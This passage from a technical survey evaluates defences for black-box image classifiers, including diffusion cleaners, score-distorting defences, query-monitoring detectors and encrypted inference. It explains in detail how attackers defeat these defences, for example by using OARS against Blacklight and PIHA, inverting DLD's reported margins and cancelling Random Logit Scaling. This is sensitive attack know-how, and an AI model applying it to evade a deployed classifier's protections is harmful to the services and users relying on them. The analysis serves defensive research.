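Newer cleaners have again reported high scores. *MimicDiffusion* reported 92.7% for a cleaner that draws a new picture from pure noise, using the input only as a guide. Standard software does not compute gradients through that guidance by default. When Kassis and colleagues turned those gradients on, they measured 2.7% if any failure counts and 25.8% under a majority vote. *TARO* (2026) reports 90.1% for its own cleaner under the smooth attack, where two ordinary diffusion cleaners scored zero. That result may hold up, but MimicDiffusion's score also looked good at first, and *TARO*'s test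 averaged over 20 random draws, compared with the 128 that Kassis and colleagues used on CIFAR-10.

All of these attackers had the classifier's weights. Hiding the weights makes the attack harder, but an attacker may already have the cleaner, which is often a public diffusion model, and perhaps the classifier's public backbone.

### Defending a copy of the hidden model

A defender can also copy the hidden model, as a model thief does, and work on the copy. *Privacy-preserving Universal Adversarial Defense for Black-box Models* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes a version of this called DUCD. It queries the hidden model on many images and trains a surrogate to minimise the sum of the absolute differences between the two models' scores over all classes. The defender owns the surrogate, so they can train it on noisy images and apply randomized smoothing to it.

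On CIFAR-10, copying a ResNet-34 took 20 million queries, or $48,000 at Clarifai's old price. The copy reached 93.0% accuracy, against 93.2% for the original. With images from a slightly different source, it reached 89.1%. At an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, the smoothed copy had a certified accuracy of 64.3%, close to the 65.2% that Li and colleagues got by smoothing with full access to the model. Zhang and colleagues' query-trained denoiser reached only 12.7% with the same 20 million queries, but it was designed for billions of queries.

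The certificate covers the copy, not the hidden model. A shop that adopts DUCD has in effect replaced the vendor's classifier with its own, which may be sensible. At 10,000 photos a day, $48,000 would pay for 20 days of 100-copy votes. But a shop's photos are larger and more varied than CIFAR-10's, so a good copy could take many more queries, and the vendor may not allow copying.

Li and colleagues also suggest using the copy as a filter that passes on only images it can certify. More than 90% of clean CIFAR-10 images passed this filter. But the hidden model is still as fragile as before, so an attacker needs only an image that the copy certifies and the hidden model misclassifies. The defender should at least check that the two models give the same label.

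The paper tests DUCD against attackers who have white-box access and know about the defence. ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks succeeded less than 20% of the time, compared with up to 90% without a defence. ℓ∞ attacks succeeded nearly 100% of the time without a defence, and DUCD usually lowered that rate by only about 10 percentage points, so the word "universal" in the title seems too strong. The ℓ∞ certificates are best ignored, because the paper lists a certified accuracy of 55% at a radius of 0.75, which is impossible if pixel values run from 0 to 1. A plain mid-grey picture would be within 0.5 of every image, so all the certified images would have to belong to one class.

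### Filtering without any training data

DUCD needs images similar to the hidden model's training data. Nayak, Khatri and colleagues (2022), in *Data-free Defense of Black Box Models Against Adversarial Attacks*, assume that the defender has none. They train a generator on unrelated images to produce synthetic images that the hidden model classifies with confidence, then train a surrogate on them. They use the surrogate to build a filter based on wavelets, which split an image into coarse averages and fine details.

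Suppose two neighbouring pixels have brightness 100 and 104. The simplest wavelet stores their average, 102, and half their difference, 2, which is called the detail. If an attacker raises the first pixel by 3 and lowers the second by 3, only the detail changes. Setting the detail to zero makes both pixels 102 with or without the attack, but it also blurs the picture.

Nayak and colleagues therefore keep all the averages and the largest 16% of the details. They chose 16% by using the surrogate to attack the synthetic images, filtering the clean and attacked versions, and counting how often the hidden model still gave the original label. Keeping more than 16% hardly raised that count. They also train a second network, through the surrogate, to restore what the filter removed.

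The defended model was AlexNet, an early image network, tested on CIFAR-10. The filter alone raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 8.6% to 21.3%, and adding the second network raised it to 40.6%. Clean accuracy fell from 82.6% to 73.8%. When the attacker used a smaller surrogate, the defense raised accuracy under attack from 11.7% to 50.6%.

The attacker in these tests used the defender's own method to extract a copy of the model and filter together, then computed the attack on that copy. This is a fair test of a transfer attacker who knows about the defence, but the 40.6% could fall a long way against an attacker who queries the finished system while searching or who has the weights. Smooth changes are a particular worry. If an attacker raises both pixels in the example by 3, the average rises to 105 and the filter keeps the change.

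### Moving the input away from the attacker's goal

Bokobza and Mirsky's own defence tries to ruin the attacker's search. When a query arrives, the defender adds a little noise and then runs a gradient attack in reverse, changing the image so that it looks more like the class the model already predicts:

x ← x − α ∇ₓ L(f(x), ŷ)

Here ŷ is the predicted class and α is the step size. The model then scores this "counter-sample" instead of the original. If an attacker makes a cat picture slightly less cat-like, the defender makes it more cat-like again before the model scores it, so the attacker learns little from the score about how to change the picture next.

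The defender needs gradients through f, so an API customer cannot use this method. It suits a supplier, or an owner who can read a model but not change it. Clean accuracy fell only slightly, from 92.1% to 91.2% on CIFAR-10 and from 75% to 74.3% on ImageNet. According to the journal version, *Counter-Samples* (2025), the average failure rate of the ten query attacks rose from 3.5% to 67.7% on CIFAR-10 and from 13% to 74.7% on ImageNet. Square Attack still succeeded on about half of the images.

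The first version also tested attackers who knew about the defence. Repeating each query ten times and averaging the answers hardly helped them, though it almost erased the protection that random noise alone gave against Square Attack. Larger steps helped more, and on CIFAR-10, steps ten times the usual size cut the failure rate of NES from 76% to 20%. On ImageNet, doubling the step size cut it from 66% to 38%. Bokobza and Mirsky describe the ImageNet defence as robust to larger steps, but an attacker can choose whichever size works best.

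Counter-samples do little against an adversarial image that the model already misclassifies when it arrives. The defender usually pushes such an image further into the wrong class. The added noise may return a weak example to the correct class, but it does not stop a strong transfer attack.

*AlignFix* (Nirala, Tian and colleagues, 2025) pairs an ordinary model with an adversarially trained one, and relies on each being fairly accurate on attacks built against the other. It uses gradients from both models to nudge the input towards the class that the ordinary model predicts. If the two models then agree, it returns their shared prediction. Otherwise, it returns the robust model's original prediction. Nirala and colleagues report that this is highly effective against score-based, label-only and transfer attacks on CIFAR and ImageNet. Those are all black-box attacks, so the results don't carry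 over to an attacker who has both models' weights. A customer who can't get gradients from the ordinary model would need a surrogate for it as well as a robust model of their own, and could then consider using the robust model alone.

### Choosing between a certified and an uncertified front end

DiffPure saves classifier queries more than computing time. At its usual ImageNet setting, it adds about as much noise as smoothing with σ = 0.25, but takes roughly 150 passes through the diffusion model to remove it. A certified vote that denoises each copy in one pass could process about 150 copies with the same computation. So a defender who can query the classifier freely, like the hospital with its sealed device, gains little by giving up the certificate. An API customer gains more because they pay for every copy in the vote.

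A ResNet-50 loses about 8 percentage points of accuracy on clean images when DiffPure cleans its inputs, and about 20 with Salman and colleagues' black-box denoiser. With Carlini and colleagues' diffusion denoiser, the loss was only about 6 points, but the classifier was stronger. These figures aren't enough to choose a method, so the defender has to measure the loss on their own images.

The larger difference is that a certificate computed correctly in 2020 still holds for that model and image, while DiffPure's headline figure held for about ten months. But the certificate covers only small ℓ2 changes, and an uncertified cleaner may stop some larger ones, at least from attackers who haven't adapted to it. Anyone who relies on such a cleaner should plan to retest it when a better attack appears, and should not count on the published robust accuracy in the meantime.

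The shop could use both methods, since the same diffusion model works for either. If it took a 100-copy vote on 500 of its 10,000 photos a day and cleaned the rest in a single pass, it would pay about $143 a day in queries, instead of $2,400 for voting on every photo. It should pick the 500 at random or by how serious a mistake would be, because a seller who can influence the choice will make sure their photo skips the vote. The phone app is the worst place for an uncertified cleaner, because an attacker who extracts the model can take the cleaner too and compute gradients through both.

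## Changing the returned scores and monitoring queries

An attacker who searches for an adversarial image by querying the model needs accurate answers and repeated access. A defender can distort the returned scores to mislead the search, or log the queries and look for the similar images that the search submits. Neither defence makes the model itself more robust, so neither stops an attacker who already has a working adversarial image.

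### Adding noise to every query

Random Noise Defense (RND, 2021) adds fresh Gaussian noise to each image before the model scores it. The attacker submits x but receives the margin for x + νu, where u is the noise and ν sets its size. Square Attack keeps a new square only if the margin falls. Late in a search, most squares change the margin very little. If the noise changes it more, the attacker often keeps bad squares and rejects good ones.

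Fu and colleagues tested RND on WideResNet-50, an ImageNet classifier, using 1,000 images that the model classified correctly. Square Attack could change each pixel value by up to 0.05 and send 2,500 queries. After the attack, the model still classified 1.6% of the images correctly with no defence, and 53.3% with noise of ν = 0.02, about five brightness steps. Without an attack, the same noise made the model misclassify 4.2% of the images.

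Attackers can counter the noise by sending each image several times and averaging the answers. When Dashtbani and colleagues sent ten copies of every query on CIFAR-10, Square Attack's success rate against RND rose from 57% to 74% at ν = 0.02, and from 57% to 83% at half as much noise. This fits Zheng and colleagues' earlier finding that noise mostly delays attackers.

### Reshaping the margin

Adversarial Attack on Attackers (AAA), from 2022, changes the scores after the model produces them, without changing the predicted label. It works on logits, the raw class scores that a model converts into probabilities. A customer who receives only probabilities can still use this kind of defence, because the difference between two logits is the logarithm of the ratio of the corresponding probabilities.

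Let L be the true margin in logits and τ a constant, which Fu and colleagues set to 6. The first version, AAA-linear, reports the margin

D(L) = 2⌊L/τ⌋τ + τ − L

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. This divides the margins into bands of width τ and turns each band upside down. Suppose an image has a true margin of 4.0, which AAA-linear reports as 2.0. The attacker tries a square that lowers the true margin to 3.9. The reported margin rises to 2.1, so the attacker discards a useful change. A square that raises the true margin to 4.3 brings the reported margin down to 1.7, and the attacker keeps it. The search drifts towards the top of the band, away from a wrong answer.

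An attacker who knows about AAA-linear can simply keep the squares that raise the reported margin. AAA's developers responded to this weakness with a second version, AAA-sine. Its formula simplifies to

D(L) = L + ατ sin(2πL/τ)

with α = 0.7. Suppose the true margin falls steadily from 6 to 0. The reported margin falls until the true margin reaches about 4.3, rises until it reaches about 1.7, and then falls again. An attacker who looks only for lower reported margins gets stuck at 4.3, and one who looks only for higher ones gets stuck at 1.7.

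Two papers from 2026 independently proposed changing direction whenever the search gets stuck. Fu and colleagues reverse after 23 attempts without progress. Dashtbani and colleagues' version, the Pendulum attack, reverses after 5 or 10. On a CIFAR-10 classifier, Pendulum raised Square Attack's success rate against AAA-sine from 45.8% to 81.4%. The average number of queries rose from 115 to 2,946, perhaps because an attacker who reverses at the bottom of a dip can climb out on the wrong side. Even so, 2,946 queries would cost about $7 at Clarifai's old price.

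### Dashed Line Defense

Fu and colleagues designed Dashed Line Defense (DLD) to mislead searches in both directions. It uses the same bands as AAA, but cuts each one into thin stripes. If r is the height of the true margin above the bottom of its band, DLD reports

- the bottom of the band + hτ + (1 − h)r, if the margin lies in an odd-numbered stripe
- the bottom of the band + hτ − hr, if it lies in an even-numbered stripe.

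In the main tests, τ was 6, h was 0.3, and each band had 50 stripes of width 0.12. As the true margin falls, the values fall in the odd stripes and rise in the even ones.

The image with a true margin of 4.0 lies in an even stripe, so DLD returns 1.8 − 0.3 × 4.0 = 0.60. The attacker's next query has a true margin of 3.9, which lies in an odd stripe, so DLD returns 1.8 + 0.7 × 3.9 = 4.53. The table shows two more candidates.

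| True margin | AAA-linear reports | DLD reports |
|---|---|---|
| 4.0 (current image) | 2.0 | 0.60 |
| 3.9 | 2.1 | 4.53 |
| 3.8 | 2.2 | 0.66 |
| 4.3 | 1.7 | 0.51 |

An attacker who looks for lower reported margins makes the same mistakes against both defences, rejecting true margins of 3.9 and 3.8 and accepting 4.3. Looking for higher reported margins instead beats AAA-linear, because the reported margin keeps rising as the true one falls. Against DLD, an attacker who does this accepts 3.9 and then gets stuck, because every smaller true margin in the band has a reported margin below 4.53.

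Fu and colleagues tested the defences with four versions of Square Attack. These are the shares of images that WideResNet-50 still classified correctly:

| Search method | No defence | RND, ν = 0.02 | AAA-linear | AAA-sine | DLD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.6% | 53.3% | 73.4% | 52.4% | 72.3% |
| Reverses when stuck | 5.9% | 55.7% | 22.2% | 36.8% | 71.9% |
| Accepts half of worse images | 36.4% | 53.1% | 70.8% | 55.8% | 64.8% |
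| Simulated annealing | 58.1% | 56.2% | 61.9% | 55.9% | 60.9% |

DLD's worst result is 60.9% of images classified correctly, against 22.2% for AAA-linear. It comes from an attack using simulated annealing, which accepts many worse images at first and fewer later. But the same attack left 58.1% of images correct on the undefended model, compared with 1.6% for the ordinary search. Annealing seems to have made the attack much weaker, so the 60.9% is poor evidence that DLD is strong. The study's two other classifiers show the same pattern. Under annealing, they scored 66.3% and 81.4% with DLD, and 61.5% and 78.0% with no defence.

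Fu and colleagues also prove an upper bound on the ordinary search's success rate, for a version of DLD that picks between the two formulas at random. If each step changes the true margin by less than c, and the image starts with a margin of at least τ, the attacker succeeds with probability at most p^⌊(τ − c)/c⌋, where p is the chance of picking the first formula. With p = 0.5, c = 0.5 and τ = 6, the bound is 0.5¹¹, or about 0.05%. In the experiment, the ordinary search fooled the model on 27.7% of images. Square Attack's large early squares probably change the margin by much more than 0.5, and some images start with margins below 6.

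They recommend the fixed stripes over the random version because an attacker can defeat random choices by repeating a query until both values appear. This takes three queries on average when the two values are equally likely, though they give the figure as five.

A more serious weakness of the fixed stripes is that an attacker who knows τ and h can tell which formula DLD used and undo it, because within a band the even stripes produce values only in the bottom 30% and the odd stripes only in the top 70%. A reported margin of 0.60 is below hτ = 1.8, so the true margin is (1.8 − 0.60)/0.3 = 4.0. A reported margin of 4.53 is above 1.8, so the true margin is (4.53 − 1.8)/0.7 = 3.9. AAA-linear is even easier to undo, since applying its formula twice gives back the true margin.

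None of the four searches in the table uses this shortcut. An attacker who used it could run the ordinary Square Attack on the recovered margins, as if the defence were absent, unless the service rounds its scores too coarsely. A defender could keep τ and h secret and change them often, but an attacker could probably estimate both from the pattern of answers. They therefore don't meet the standard that Carlini and colleagues set for a legitimate secret.

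### Random Logit Scaling

Dashtbani and colleagues' own defence, Random Logit Scaling (RLS), multiplies all the logits by one random number m, which it draws anew for each query:

z′ = m × z, with m uniform between a and b

As long as m is positive, the classes stay in the same order. The ratio between any two probabilities becomes (p₁/p₂)^m. If the top class is twice as likely as the runner-up, the reported ratio is 1.4 when m = 0.5 and 8 when m = 3. Two nearly identical images can therefore get very different confidence scores, so the attacker can't tell whether the last change helped.

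On ImageNet, RLS cut Square Attack's success rate against a ResNet-50 from 100% to 59.6% with m between 0.5 and 10, and to 48.5% with m between 0.5 and 1,000. The wider range nearly hides the scores, because m is above 10 about 99% of the time. At those values, a class that is twice as likely as the next appears more than 1,000 times as likely.

Averaging ten answers helped attackers less against RLS than against RND. On CIFAR-10, it raised Square Attack's success rate from 40% to 55% for the narrow range and from 36% to 43% for the wide one. In the examples Dashtbani and colleagues plotted, averages of 100 answers per step followed the true loss closely.

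But averaging is a clumsy way to remove a multiplier that applies equally to every score. An attacker who receives three logits can compute (z₁ − z₂)/(z₁ − z₃), where z₁ is the highest, and the multiplier m cancels. For example, logits of 5, 3 and 1 give 0.5, and doubling them to 10, 6 and 2 gives the same result. The ratio reaches zero exactly when the top two classes tie, so an attacker can use it to guide a search. Dashtbani and colleagues assume that the attacker sees the scaled logits, so a search using this ratio would test RLS better than averaging does.

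### Distorting scores or hiding them

AAA, DLD and RLS never change the label, so they don't protect against label-only attacks or transfer attacks. Both 2026 papers acknowledge this for label-only attacks. Attackers can ignore the scores, so distorting them can't protect a model better than removing them. Removing them is the better choice when users need only the label.

Distorting the scores makes sense only when users need them, but it also harms those users. A true margin of 4.0 means that the top class is about 55 times as likely as the runner-up. DLD reports this margin as 0.60, which makes the top class appear only 1.8 times as likely. A doctor who relies on the reported margin might order an unnecessary test.

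Defences differ in their effect on calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and how often it is right. Dashtbani and colleagues measured an error of 2.7% for an undefended CIFAR-10 classifier, 4.0% with the narrow version of RLS and 4.5% with the wide one. AAA-sine lowered it to 2.2%, because AAA also adjusts the logits to bring confidence closer to accuracy.

### Recognising a search from its queries

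Query monitoring, or stateful detection, compares each query with earlier ones and leaves the returned scores unchanged. As *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019) explains, an attacker's successive queries tend to lie close together, because each round of the attack samples points near the current image and then changes that image only slightly. Ordinary users mostly send unrelated images.

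The 2019 detector keeps a separate history for each account. A neural network turns every image into a list of numbers, and the detector bans an account when a new list is too close, on average, to its 50 nearest neighbours in that history. Attackers can get around a ban by opening more accounts. In *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*, Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023) needed an average of two accounts to get a Square Attack past this detector and 21 to get HopSkipJump past it.

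*Blacklight* (2020) describes a detector that compares queries from all users. For ImageNet pictures, it works as follows:

1. Round the pixel values coarsely, into bins 50 brightness steps wide.
2. Slide a window of 50 values along the picture and compute a hash of each window. A hash is a number that is the same for identical windows and completely different for any others.
3. Keep 50 of the hashes as the picture's fingerprint, always choosing those that rank highest, so that similar pictures keep the same ones.
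4. Refuse the query if more than half of its fingerprint matches that of any stored query.

A small change to the picture leaves most of the rounded values, and so most of the fingerprint, unchanged. PIHA, a 2023 detector, instead bases its fingerprint on visual appearance. It blurs the picture, keeps only the hue, adds up the values in each block of 7 by 7 pixels and records how each block compares with its neighbours.

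In Feng and colleagues' tests on ImageNet, these detectors stopped nearly all ordinary attacks, although Square Attack still beat PIHA on 28% of images. Randomly rotating, shifting and zooming each query did not help most attackers, because it disrupted the model's answers as well as the fingerprints. Blacklight clears its stored fingerprints about once a day. Its developers estimate that an attacker who paused until each reset would need about three years to complete the fastest successful attack.

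### Using the refusals against the detector

An attacker learns from every refusal that two queries were too similar. Feng and colleagues use this in Oracle-guided Adaptive Rejection Sampling (OARS), which can be added to most query attacks. For the NES attack, OARS first searches for the smallest amount of random noise that usually gets past the detector. It sends images with noise added, counts the refusals, and raises the noise if there are too many or lowers it otherwise, halving the search range each time. The attack then estimates the gradient with that much noise and draws a new sample whenever the detector refuses one.

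OARS tunes the size of each step in the same way. In label-only attacks, it also limits how finely the attacker searches for the decision boundary. The attacker doesn't need to know which detector is running. These are the results on ImageNet, with SurFree as a further label-only attack:

| Attack | Detector | Success without OARS | Success with OARS | Average queries with OARS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
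| NES | Blacklight | 0% | 100% | 10,551 |
| NES | PIHA | 14% | 92% | 8,578 |
| Square Attack | Blacklight | 0% | 84% | 173 |
| Square Attack | PIHA | 28% | 87% | 203 |
| SurFree | Blacklight | 0% | 93% | 1,006 |
| SurFree | PIHA | 0% | 100% | 1,892 |
| HopSkipJump | Blacklight | 0% | 50% | 27,620 |
| HopSkipJump | PIHA | 0% | 91% | 29,998 |

On every dataset, one or more attacks succeeded at least 99% of the time against each detector. OARS takes more queries than an attack on an unprotected model, but Feng and colleagues estimate the extra cost at no more than about $18 per image.

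Feng and colleagues tested one repair, running Blacklight and PIHA together on CIFAR-10, but Square Attack with OARS still succeeded 95% of the time. They also considered returning a random label instead of a refusal to hide the detector's decision, but an innocent user who sent the same picture twice might then get a wrong answer.

### Why detectors can't just be stricter

A defender could make the detector also flag pictures that are less alike. Feng and colleagues tried this with Blacklight on about a million small pictures. The share of innocent pictures it flagged rose from 0.2% to 0.9%, but every attack they tried still succeeded more than 63% of the time because OARS spread its queries further apart.

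Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, analyse the conflict with a simple model. Imagine pictures with a single pixel value, and a detector that rounds it to the nearest whole number and raises an alarm if it has seen that number before. Natural pictures cluster around different whole numbers. An attacker starts from one of them and adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation β. The detection rate is then at most

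1 − (2 − 2Φ(0.5/β))(1 − F)

where F is the false-alarm rate and Φ(s) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below s. With F at 1%, the limit is about 95% for β = 0.25 and only 39% for β = 1. To catch the second attacker, the detector would need wider rounding bins, and those would start to lump different natural pictures together.

The full formula raises the first bracket to the power d, the number of pixel values. For a real image this makes the bracket practically zero, so the limit is almost 100% and barely restricts a detector. Hooda and colleagues' measurements are more useful. They tested Blacklight and PIHA on up to a million images and found that catching more attack queries always meant more false alarms, and that the trade-off got worse as the attacker's noise increased. They also found that gradients estimated with more noise were less useful to the attacker. Monitoring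 can therefore slow an attack it fails to detect, but OARS succeeded despite this.

### Looking at the whole sequence

Newer detectors analyze a series of queries together. The detector in *Query Provenance Analysis* (QPA; Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) links each new query to the most similar earlier one, which gradually builds a graph. An attack produces a cluster of samples around one image, then moves to a new image and produces another cluster, and so on. Innocent queries form small, scattered groups. QPA first discards graphs whose queries are not unusually similar. A neural network then analyzes the shape of any remaining graph with more than 15 queries.

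Across four datasets, attacks using OARS succeeded 4.1% of the time against QPA, compared with 77.6% against Blacklight and 87.7% against PIHA. Against QPA, none succeeded on ImageNet, and the highest success rate was 20%, for Square Attack on CIFAR-10, where some attacks finished in fewer than ten queries.

QPA usually needs about 20 queries to detect an attack, and it clears its records every 24 hours. A patient attacker could stop each day before the alarm and continue the next. Li and colleagues dismiss this because the average attack in their tests needs 6,721 queries, which would take 333 days at 20 a day. But an attacker could choose a faster method, such as Square Attack, which needed an average of only 73 queries on an ordinary ResNet-50, or about four days at that rate. A seller with twenty photos could work on all of them at once, since queries about different photos would probably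 form separate graphs.

Other detectors examine how a sequence of queries develops over time. Park, McLaughlin and Alouani proposed one in 2025 that analyses the updates between queries. Lee, Fang and Chang (2026), in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, collect similar queries and check whether the model's scores for them follow a trend. Frames from a security camera look alike, but their scores should vary independently. An attacker chooses each query in response to earlier scores, so the scores depend on one another. Once the detector has 15 similar queries, it applies the Ljung–Box test, a standard statistical test for this dependence. In one experiment, it flagged all 200 attack sequences and none of the 600 innocent ones, which included camera stills and noisy copies of a single picture.

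Lee and colleagues also found an easy way to evade Blacklight. The attacker shifts one pixel in every window by a full rounding step, which changes nearly every hash. Their own detector rounds partly at random to make this harder.

They report that no attack with OARS got past the new detector's similarity check. However, their version of OARS also scored 0% against Blacklight on CIFAR-10, where Feng and colleagues had reached 82% with HopSkipJump and 98% with another label-only attack. Their version was much weaker, so its failure against the new detector is not convincing evidence that the detector stops OARS.

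### False alarms at a million queries a day

Most queries to a popular service are innocent, so even a false-alarm rate of a fraction of a percent can flag many of them. The table shows how many false alarms several published rates would produce in a million innocent queries. The ImageNet rates are averages over Li and colleagues' six tests, and the video frames come from YouTube clips of faces.

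| Pictures | Detector | False-alarm rate | False alarms per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small varied pictures | Blacklight | 0.2% | 2,000 |
| Small varied pictures | Blacklight, stricter | 0.9% | 9,000 |
| ImageNet photos | Blacklight | 0.125% | 1,250 |
| ImageNet photos | QPA | 0.015% | 150 |
| Video frames | Blacklight | 31.7% | 317,000 |
| Video frames | QPA | 0.23% | 2,300 |

The type of traffic matters more than the choice of detector. Sellers in an online shop often upload several photos of one product taken from nearly the same position, and these may resemble video frames more than ImageNet images. The shop should measure the detector's false-alarm rate on its own photos before it refuses anyone.

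How many alarms are real also depends on how many attack queries there are. If A of N queries belong to attacks, and the detector flags a share s of those and a share F of the rest, the share of alarms that are real is

sA / (sA + F(N − A))

Suppose one attacker sends 1,000 of the day's million queries, using ordinary Square Attack on ImageNet-like photos. Blacklight flags 98% of them, which gives 980 real alarms and about 1,250 false ones, so 44% of its alarms are real. QPA flags 99%, and 87% of its alarms are real. If the attack takes only 73 queries, QPA misses about the first 18 and flags the other 55, so only 27% of its alarms are real. The share for Blacklight falls to 5%.

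A false alarm does more harm when it leads to an account ban. Suppose that the million queries come from 10,000 customers who send 100 each, and that each legitimate query has an independent 0.2% chance of setting off a false alarm. A customer then has a 1 − 0.998¹⁰⁰, or 18%, chance of at least one false alarm in a day. A service that banned people after a single alarm would lose about 1,800 innocent customers on the first day. If it waited for five alarms in a day, it would almost never ban an innocent customer by chance, and most simple attacks would still reach that number quickly. But false alarms are not really independent. A customer who uploads fifty frames of one video could set off dozens at once, so a person should review the account before the service closes it.

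The service could also record alarms and act on them later. This would deny OARS the immediate refusals it learns from. But the service would answer every query in the meantime, so a short attack could be over before anyone looked at the log.

### Who can use these defences

Monitoring works best for the vendor, who sees the queries of all customers. If a seller develops an adversarial photo by querying the vendor's API directly, those queries don't appear in the online shop's log. The shop should therefore ask whether the vendor monitors for attacks and would tell customers about them.

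Neither defence helps the phone app's maker, since attackers can remove both. A service that runs on encrypted inputs can't compare pictures because it can't read them. Monitoring suits the hospital better, because it knows who uses its diagnostic device and can investigate a run of near-identical scans, though several scans of one patient in a single session could also trigger an alarm.

Attackers who need very few queries can finish before QPA or Lee and colleagues' detector raises an alarm, since both require 15 or more similar queries. BASES, for example, averaged 2.9 queries per image against Google Cloud Vision. Blacklight and PIHA are more likely to catch such an attack because they need to match only one earlier query. In Li and colleagues' ImageNet tests, both detected ordinary Square Attack after an average of two queries. Monitoring can also hinder model extraction, which takes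 many more queries. Hooda and colleagues cite a detector, SEAT, that can force an attacker to open as many as 65 accounts to copy one model.

A supplier who must return scores could both distort them and monitor queries. Random noise or scaling makes attackers more likely to repeat queries, and exact repeats are the easiest pattern to detect in a query log. The supplier would have to test the combination against an attacker who uses OARS and knows how to undo the distortion.

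## Models run under encryption or in secure enclaves

Some services run a model on data they cannot read. The client encrypts an image, the server computes on the encrypted version, and only the client can decrypt the answer. Other services run the model in a secure enclave, a protected area of a processor that even the machine's owner is not meant to read. Both methods hide information, but neither corrects a model's mistakes. If a model f misclassifies the image x + d, then running f on the encrypted image and decrypting the result gives the same wrong class. *Faster CryptoNets* (2018), which describes one such encrypted system, acknowledges that black-box attacks still work because encryption leaves the answers unchanged.

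### Computing on numbers the server can't read

Homomorphic encryption lets a server calculate with encrypted numbers. Most encrypted neural networks use a scheme called CKKS, explained in *Encrypted Neural Networks without Overflows* (Kern, Manino and colleagues, 2026). The client packs an image's pixel values into a long list and encrypts it. The server can then add two encrypted lists, multiply them entry by entry, or rotate the entries of a list to new positions. The client decrypts the result and gets approximately what the same steps would have given on the original numbers. Each multiplication uses up one of a limited number of levels, and a deep network has to restore them with a slow procedure called bootstrapping.

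Convolutions and fully connected layers consist of additions and multiplications, so they work under encryption. Computing a ReLU requires checking whether a number is positive, which the server can't do when the number is encrypted. The usual solution is to replace the ReLU with a polynomial that has nearly the same shape over the expected range of inputs. For example, 0.09 + 0.5x + 0.47x² stays within 0.1 of the ReLU for x between −1 and 1. Polynomials of higher degree fit better but need more multiplications.

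Picking the highest of ten scores also takes comparisons, which are just as awkward, so servers often return every score and leave the client to find the highest. This gives a client who wants to attack the model the detailed feedback that a score-based attack needs.

### The price of a vote

Encrypted inference is slow even for small models. *NPUFHE* (2026) reports that ResNet-20, a small classifier, takes 810.7 seconds to process one encrypted CIFAR-10 picture on a CPU and 9.87 seconds on an Ascend, an AI chip from Huawei. Encryption lowers accuracy from 92.41% to 92.21%. Randomized smoothing runs the model on many noisy copies of each picture, which multiplies the time by the number of copies. The table's figures are calculated for one machine that processes the copies one after another, with σ = 0.25 and all the votes in agreement.

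| Copies | Certified radius | Time on the Ascend | Time on the CPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 10 seconds | 14 minutes |
| 100 | 0.375 | 16 minutes | 23 hours |
| 1,000 | 0.62 | 2.7 hours | 9 days |
| 10,000 | 0.80 | 27 hours | 94 days |

Other systems are faster on a CPU. *Pacifo* (2026) runs a slimmed-down ResNet-20 in 135 seconds with eight threads, and a much smaller version in 17 seconds, although its accuracy is only 88.2%. But an ordinary ResNet-20 would also need a denoiser, and running a large denoiser under encryption is not yet feasible. *AscendFHE* (2026) takes 10 seconds for ResNet-20 and 13.6 hours for a test with Llama 3 8B, a language model with eight billion weights.

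### Which side can defend the model

Suppose a hospital sends encrypted scans to an outside diagnostic service, and someone tampers with a scan before the hospital encrypts it. Because the hospital can read its own scans, it can add the noise, run the denoiser and count the votes itself, so the server only has to run the classifier.

The server can do much less to defend the model when the client is the attacker. A burglar could open an account with an encrypted home-camera service, search for a picture that the model accepts as a resident, and then hold it up to somebody else's camera. The server can count and limit the burglar's queries, but it can't see that they are nearly identical. The operations that CKKS allows determine which of the earlier defences the server can still use.

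| Defence | What the server has to do under encryption |
|---|---|
| Adversarial training | Nothing extra, because the training takes place beforehand |
| Noise on the input or the scores | One addition, which is cheap |
| Random Logit Scaling | One multiplication by a random number |
| Dashed Line Defense, or returning only the label | Rounding or comparisons, which are expensive |
| JPEG compression or Blacklight's fingerprints | Rounding, and for Blacklight also hashing, on every picture |

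Random Logit Scaling also takes little computation, but the client can still undo it by taking ratios of the logits. Adding noise is the more natural choice. Xue, Zheng and Lou (2026) tested it in *RobPI*, along with an attack designed for encrypted services. The attack changes one wave pattern in the image at a time, starting with the smoothest patterns and the largest steps, and keeps each change that moves the scores in the direction the attacker wants.

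On a small CIFAR-10 network adapted for encryption, the attack produced a chosen wrong answer for 94.2% of images, using an average of 201 queries. At the Ascend's speed for ResNet-20, 201 queries would take 33 minutes. Square Attack succeeded on 71.6% of images with about 302 queries. The abstract of *RobPI* reports three to eight times fewer queries, but in this comparison the attack used only a third fewer. The changes to the images were also large. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, their average ℓ2 length of 4.87 corresponds to about 22 brightness steps per value, while the usual CIFAR-10 limit is 8.

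Xue and colleagues then compared several defences against this attack:

| Defence | Clean accuracy | Attack fails to get a chosen answer | Attack fails to get any wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise on the input | 72.9% | 39.2% | 2.0% |
| Noise on the input, also used in training | 73.7% | 56.3% | 10.4% |
| Adversarial training | 67.9% | 86.2% | 49.1% |
| Noise on the scores | 74.1% | 88.0% | 56.2% |
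| Noise on the scores, also used in training | 74.6% | 91.9% | 63.4% |

Adding noise to the scores worked best, but the attacker had only about 300 queries to get a chosen answer and 200 to get any wrong one. The adversarial training was also light, with attacked images making up a tenth of the training set.

A short calculation shows why the query limit matters. The attacker compares the scores of two successive queries, and each score carries noise of standard deviation σ. If the true scores differ by A, the noise reverses the comparison with probability

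1/2 − 1/2 · erf(|A| / 2σ)

where erf is the error function, a rescaled version of the normal distribution. With the σ of 0.1 that Xue and colleagues used and a true difference of 0.05, the noise misleads the attacker 36% of the time. If the attacker sends every query ten times and averages the answers, this falls to 13%.

Xue and colleagues tested an attacker who averages the answers to repeated queries, but kept the total at 300 queries. With three copies of each query, the attack's failure rate fell from 91.9% to 83.5%. With five, it returned to 92% because the attacker could try only 60 changes. An attacker who could send more queries would probably do better. To counter averaging, they propose noise with an average of 3 instead of zero, and measured a failure rate of 90.7% with it. But a constant added to every score disappears when the attacker subtracts one score from another, so this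 change should make no difference to an attacker who averages enough answers.

### What polynomials do to robustness

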